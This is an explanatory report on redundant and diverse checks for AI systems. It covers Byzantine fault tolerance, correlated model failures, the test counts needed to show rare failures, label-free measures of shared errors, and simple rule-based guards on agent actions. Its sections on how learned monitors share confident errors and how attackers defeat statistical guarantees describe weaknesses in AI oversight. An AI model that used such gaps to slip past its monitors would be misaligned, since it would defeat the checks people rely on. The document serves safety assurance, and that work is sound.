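For many tasks, no simple rule describes what is safe. A rule can stop an AI agent from deleting files outside one folder or paying more than a set amount, but no short rule can distinguish good medical advice from harmful advice, because that depends on the patient and on what the advice leaves out. For such tasks, developers can use another learned model as the monitor, but it may share the weaknesses of the model it monitors. They can instead restrict the system to actions that a rule does cover, for instance by allowing payments only to approved accounts, but this makes the system less useful.

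A simple program can also serve as a backup. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) suggest running a rule-based system alongside neural networks for situations the networks might all misjudge. They compare this to the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran identical software and a fifth ran independently written software in case a design fault disabled the other four. They also point out that a single monitor has no backup of its own.

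### People as a different kind of component

People learn from experience that language models don't have, and they can question whether the task itself makes sense, so they may notice errors that several models share. They also get tired, work slowly and make mistakes that a model wouldn't. The best evidence that people and models fail differently comes from programming.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired old programs from the UVa Online Judge with programs by 14 language models. One of the tasks was the number-sequence problem that van der Meulen had studied. The researchers compared pools of programs that failed on an average of one input in 10,000:

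| Pair | How many times less often the pair fails than one program |
|---|---|
| Two programs by people | 168 |
| Two programs by language models | 3,345 |
| One by a person, one by a model | 6,342 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 |

In some other pools for this task, the mixed pairs failed together even less often than they would have if their failures were independent. The theory of forced diversity allows for this negative covariance.

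The reason was probably a single mistake. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, people's programs failed about 43% of the time and commercial models' programs about 2.5%. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so the mistake is almost certainly the assumption about order that van der Meulen found in people's programs. Smaller open models' programs often failed on these tests too, so pairing one with a person's program wouldn't have avoided the problem.

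The pattern reversed on a second task, factorising factorials. Language models failed on nearly every test much more often than people did, possibly because they got the output format wrong. On a third task, mixed pairs again did better than pairs from one source, but their failures were still far from independent.

These ratios are averages over pools in which most programs had no faults, so they depend on a small number of faulty programs. The human programs were also written before people used language models. A programmer who now starts from a model's suggestion may repeat its mistakes.

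Reviewers can lose their independence in the same way. People who supervise an automatic system may come to accept its output without checking it, which is called automation bias. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and a careful reviewer misses a fifth of those errors. Review would then reduce the error rate to 2%. If the reviewer checks only half of the cases and approves the rest unread, the error rate is 6%. Reviewers would stay more independent if they gave their own answer before seeing the model's output, but this takes longer.

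deVadoss and Artzt add that human approval can't work for decisions that a machine has to make in a fraction of a second. In such systems, people can contribute their different judgement only in advance, by writing the rules, choosing the tests and deciding when the machine should stop.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Byzantine fault tolerance, a method from distributed computing, provides a guarantee that holds even if some parts behave maliciously, as long as only a limited number fail. The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors.

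To tolerate f faulty parts, the method needs at least 3f + 1 parts, and 2f + 1 of them have to approve a decision. For one faulty part, that means four parts and three approvals. The faulty part might send a vote for braking to some of the others and a vote for driving on to the rest. But any two groups of three out of the four parts share at least two members, and at least one of those works correctly. A correctly working part won't approve both actions, so the system can't approve both.

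*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses only 2f + 1 language-model agents, on the grounds that their errors are not malicious. This works if a reliable program counts the votes and at most f agents are wrong, as it did for triplicated circuits.

Both rules depend on the limit f, and common causes can make far more than f parts fail at once. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee is then void, which is why they recommend diverse models, hardware and training data. Suppose each part fails on 10% of inputs. Using the beta distribution to model correlated failures, as before, we can calculate how often the number of failures exceeds the limit:

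| Parts | Failures tolerated | Limit exceeded, independent failures | Limit exceeded, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10.2% |

If the failures are correlated, the guarantee doesn't hold about as often as a single part fails, and adding parts hardly helps. The system may still make the right decision when the guarantee doesn't hold.

Agreement can also be the wrong goal. deVadoss and Artzt describe a car in which four modules identify an object as a plastic bag and a fifth identifies it as a person. The four outvote the fifth, and the car drives on. If the object is a person, the vote has overruled the only correct module, perhaps the only one whose sensor had a clear view. Letting any one module trigger the brakes would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

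Some researchers weight the votes so that a correct minority can win. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) weights them by estimates of each agent's confidence, and reports good results even when six of seven agents (85.7%) were faulty, whereas the standard rule tolerates only two of seven. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on faulty agents reporting their confidence honestly. In its own method, the receiving agent judges how much to trust each answer. This prevents a faulty agent from exaggerating its confidence, but a receiver with the same misconception as the sender may still find the wrong answer convincing.

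## How can shared failures be measured before deployment?

A designer who pairs a camera with a radar, or one language model with another, needs to know how often both will fail on the same input. For a critical system, the acceptable rate may be one in a million or lower, and it takes a great many tests to show that failures are that rare.

### How many tests does a rare failure need?

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, it passes N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million inputs therefore needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total.

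Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a system rarely fails. If two parts each fail once in a thousand inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. Showing a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests. Because either result could be wrong by chance, 95% confidence in both takes about 3,700 tests for each part, or 7,400 in total, compared with three million to test the pair directly.

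The tests also have to be independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a long run of passes can mean either that the system has no faults or that the tests are so alike that they amount to one test repeated. More tests of the same kind can't show which is true. For example, three million video frames from one sunny motorway journey reveal little about driving in a city at night.

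### What correlation does to the saving

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Germany had about one road death for every 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. They estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception system is good enough for the car to be at least ten times as safe as a human driver. Under their most favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

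If two subsystems fail independently, the number falls to 52 million images, which would cost about €40 million to label at the same price. If their errors have a correlation of just 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion images, or about €29 billion.

The correlation term in the joint failure rate explains the jump. When failures are rare, it dominates, and the pair fails only about 1/ρ times less often than a single part. For a pair that may fail together once in a million inputs, this gives:

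| Error correlation | Highest failure rate allowed for each part | Tests needed for each part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 250,000 | 920,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600,000 | 2.2 million |

In the last row, testing the two parts on separate inputs takes 4.4 million tests, more than the 3 million needed to test the pair directly.

These figures also hold only if the tester already knows the correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many tests as testing the pair directly. If two parts each fail once in a thousand inputs, independent failures would coincide once in a million, so testers need millions of inputs to tell whether they coincide more often. With a correlation of 0.01, the pair would have a 96% chance of showing no joint failure in 3,700 tests.

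To see what correlations are realistic, the researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and the photographs in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the same data had an error correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Changing the network design or the method of setting the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlations to 0.58 and 0.65.

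The networks shared nearly all of their confident errors. On the eighth of letters where they were most confident, the correlation was 1.0 even with separate training data, compared with 0.27 on the eighth where they were least confident. Mislabelled images may explain part of this, because two good networks would both confidently give the right answer and be marked wrong. But a car that slows down when its networks are uncertain is still exposed to their confident errors, which a second network seems least likely to catch.

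A training penalty for repeating the other network's mistakes lowered the correlation on letters from about 0.7 to 0.5, which raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A much stronger penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%.

Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that correlations like the ones they measured would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

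The study's networks were wrong on roughly 10% to 35% of images, so the results don't show how correlated the rare failures of a good perception system would be. The short programs that van der Meulen studied failed together about 100 times less often than alone, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01. A camera and a radar also differ far more than two views of a digit do. But a developer can't assume a low correlation for a new pair, and the study shows how much work it takes to prove one.

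### Limiting what a vote or router could gain

Many developers only want to know whether adding more models would improve accuracy enough to justify the cost. A few hundred test questions can sometimes show that it wouldn't. A vote, router or cascade can't be more accurate than 1 − β, where β is the all-fail rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen uses test results and an exact confidence interval to put an upper limit on the possible gain.

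On the main mathematics test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 questions. The lower end of the 95% interval for the all-fail rate is 3.0%, the rate at which 17 or more such questions would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Even at that rate, no vote, router or cascade could be right more than 97.0% of the time. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so combining models could add at most 13.4 percentage points. A developer who needs a gain of 15 points to cover the cost can therefore reject combining these models before building anything. This calculation treats the best model's accuracy as exactly known, and a stricter one would allow for uncertainty in it.

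Someone estimating the risk in a chain of checkers needs the upper end of the interval instead (8.1% here), because the true all-fail rate may be higher than the estimate.

The limit is uninformative if the test contains no all-fail questions. The multiple-choice science test had none, so the lower end of the interval is zero and the limit on the gain equals the best model's error rate, 15.4%.

A real system may fall far short of a high limit. On a mix of easier questions, perfect routing among 15 models would have gained 4.4 points over the best one. Chen tried four routers, and the most successful captured 9% of that gain, which could easily be due to chance. Another router used GPT-5-mini to choose a model based on each question and a summary of every model's strengths, but it sent every question to the model that was best overall.

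Counting all-fail questions requires knowing the right answers, although Chen at one point describes the method as needing no labels. The test questions must also resemble those that users will ask. On the multiple-choice science test, the all-fail rate was below 3%, but it was 12.7% without the answer options. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice result for an application with free-form answers would have badly underestimated shared failures.

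### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Developers often lack correct answers for the inputs that matter most, since a system that could reliably produce them would not need a checker. Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for shared errors that testers can prove without knowing the correct answers. They tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, logical inference and film reviews.

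The method presents claims in pairs of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. A tester can count such cases without knowing which claim is false. Their share of all pairs, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on the joint failure rate.

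Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the real joint failure rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and don't show which claim is true.

For the same reason, there is no useful upper bound on the joint failure rate without labels. The only guaranteed bound comes from treating every claim that both models accept as false. For a typical pair of models, this bound was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the real joint failure rate was between 2% and 33%.

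The floor could be calculated on four of the datasets, because the claims about popular misconceptions had no exact opposites. How much of the shared error it caught depended on how the researchers obtained the models' verdicts:

| Source of the verdicts | Share of joint failures that the floor caught |
|---|---|
| Models' yes-or-no outputs | 71–98% |
| The same outputs, adjusted for a tendency to answer yes | 30–78% |
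| Probes trained on one claim from each pair | 20–98% |
| Probes trained on both claims | 5–77% |

The first row looks impressive mainly because the models often answered yes to everything. Probes trained on both claims learned to answer consistently, so their remaining errors were mostly consistent too. Training checkers not to contradict themselves may therefore lower the floor without reducing shared errors. The floor can also be too high if some automatically generated claim pairs contain two true claims.

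On the three harder datasets, after the adjustment for yes-answers, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved 2% to 11% of these claims false.

Gorbett and colleagues also used the labels to test whether models from different families share fewer errors. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the joint failure rate barely differed, at 9.8% within and 8.9% across. With another kind, the correlation was lower across families (0.35) than within them (0.42), but the joint failure rate was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Two of the families had only one model each, both less accurate than average, which raised the joint failure rate for mixed pairs. Without those two models, the joint failure rate for the second kind of probe was 8.4% both within and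 across families.

The gain was small partly because the probes accepted about a fifth of the false claims, and at such high error rates even independent failures often coincide. For parts that fail on 1% of inputs, the same drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint failures by more than a quarter, so the result is a poor guide to very reliable systems.

These results show why a buyer should measure both accuracy and overlap. Joint failure rates ranged from about 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, varying far more than they did with model family. Choosing the pair with the lowest correlation did not minimize joint failures. On the simple facts, that pair failed together on 4.9% of false claims because its models were weaker, while the best pair failed together on 0.6%.

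To locate shared errors, the researchers trained a detector on both models' internal activity to rank jointly accepted claims by how suspicious they looked. It scored 82% on claims from the dataset it had trained on, using the same ranking score as before, where chance is 50%. On new datasets, the average fell to between 64% and 66%, depending on the probe. For some pairs, the detector did worse than chance, so a reviewer who followed its ranking would have found fewer errors than by picking claims at random.

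A simpler method needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It ranked claims by the confidence of the less confident probe and scored 71% or 77%, depending on the kind of probe. A team with no labelled examples from its own application would do better to review these low-confidence claims than to borrow a detector trained elsewhere. But all these tests used fixed claims. Models that check each other's writing may share more errors, and the researchers did not test this.

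### A checker that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying two probabilities is legitimate. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to credibly claim that it has no faults, and it was allowed to fail once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

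Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system never fails, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails.
3. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
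4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it has no effect on whether A fails on the next demand. The chance of both is p_A × p_B.

The product is an upper limit on the system's failure rate. This limit holds even if some inputs are difficult for both channels, the problem in the Eckhardt and Lee model, because p_B is the probability that channel B has a fault, and the difficulty of an input doesn't affect whether a fault is present.

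Assessors don't know either probability exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that would defeat both channels:

chance of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B. Adding C to the product of p_A and p_B then gives about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. Reducing p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each would make their product negligible, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. They also cite a rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", that holds even when an assessor's doubts are not independent. Under this rule, someone who is 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure of the same for p_B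 can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands.

The weak point is p_B, because no test measures it directly. Assessors have to judge it from the simplicity of the design, formal proofs and a test record without failures. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that assessors have little experience making such judgements.

A correct monitor is also useless if another part of the system blocks its alarm. In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in control was sending the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed.

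### When could an AI system meet the conditions?

A learned model can serve as channel A, since random testing can estimate its failure rate, but it is a poor candidate for channel B. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which engineers consider infeasible for machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise describes keeping machine learning out of the guards as reasonable, because machine learning could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

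Simple code isn't enough if it gets its information from a learned model. *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, also by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), points out that many AI systems act on a picture of the world built by learned perception, whose accuracy nobody can assure. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states that a guard is sound only if every action it allows is acceptable in every situation that could have produced what the guard observed. If a camera network sometimes reports a clear road when a cyclist is there, a guard that receives only that report can't safely allow the car to drive on.

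The conditions are easier to meet when the guard can inspect the action itself. Suppose an AI agent makes payments, and a few lines of ordinary code block any payment above £1,000 or to an account that isn't on an approved list. If the agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task out of 1,000, and assessors estimate a 1% chance that the guard has a flaw, a forbidden payment goes through in at most about 1 in 100,000 tasks, plus C. C would have to cover a wrong entry on the approved list and any way for the agent to move money without passing the guard. The guard also wouldn't stop a foolish payment that is within the rules.

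A proof checker is another candidate, because it applies fixed rules to a proof it can read in full. But even small, carefully studied programs can have flaws. In 2026, people found serious bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers.

### Tests against an attacker

Littlewood and Rushby's method of estimating p_A requires test inputs to appear exactly as often as they would in real use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a statistical guarantee that similarly bounds the error rate only on inputs drawn from the system's normal operation. An attacker changes how often each input appears, so the estimate and the guarantee may not hold during an attack.

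If two models fail together on one input in a billion, three million random tests have a 99.7% chance of finding no joint failure, but an attacker needs only one such input.

The earlier arithmetic doesn't apply to failed attacks either. If testers try 3,000 attacks and none works, they can't conclude that fewer than one attack in 1,000 will succeed, because their attempts aren't a random sample of what future attackers will do. Adaptive attacks on the whole system are better evidence, but only about the methods testers have tried.

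Littlewood and Rushby's limit is still somewhat useful here. If an attacker can make channel A fail at will, p_A becomes 1 and the limit becomes C + (1 − C) × p_B. A guard with a 1% chance of being flawed then leaves about a 1% chance that an attacker can get through, provided that the claim that the guard is perfect covers tampered inputs. A learned checker that misses one harmful output in a million has a much better record on random inputs, but it certainly has a flaw that an attacker could find.
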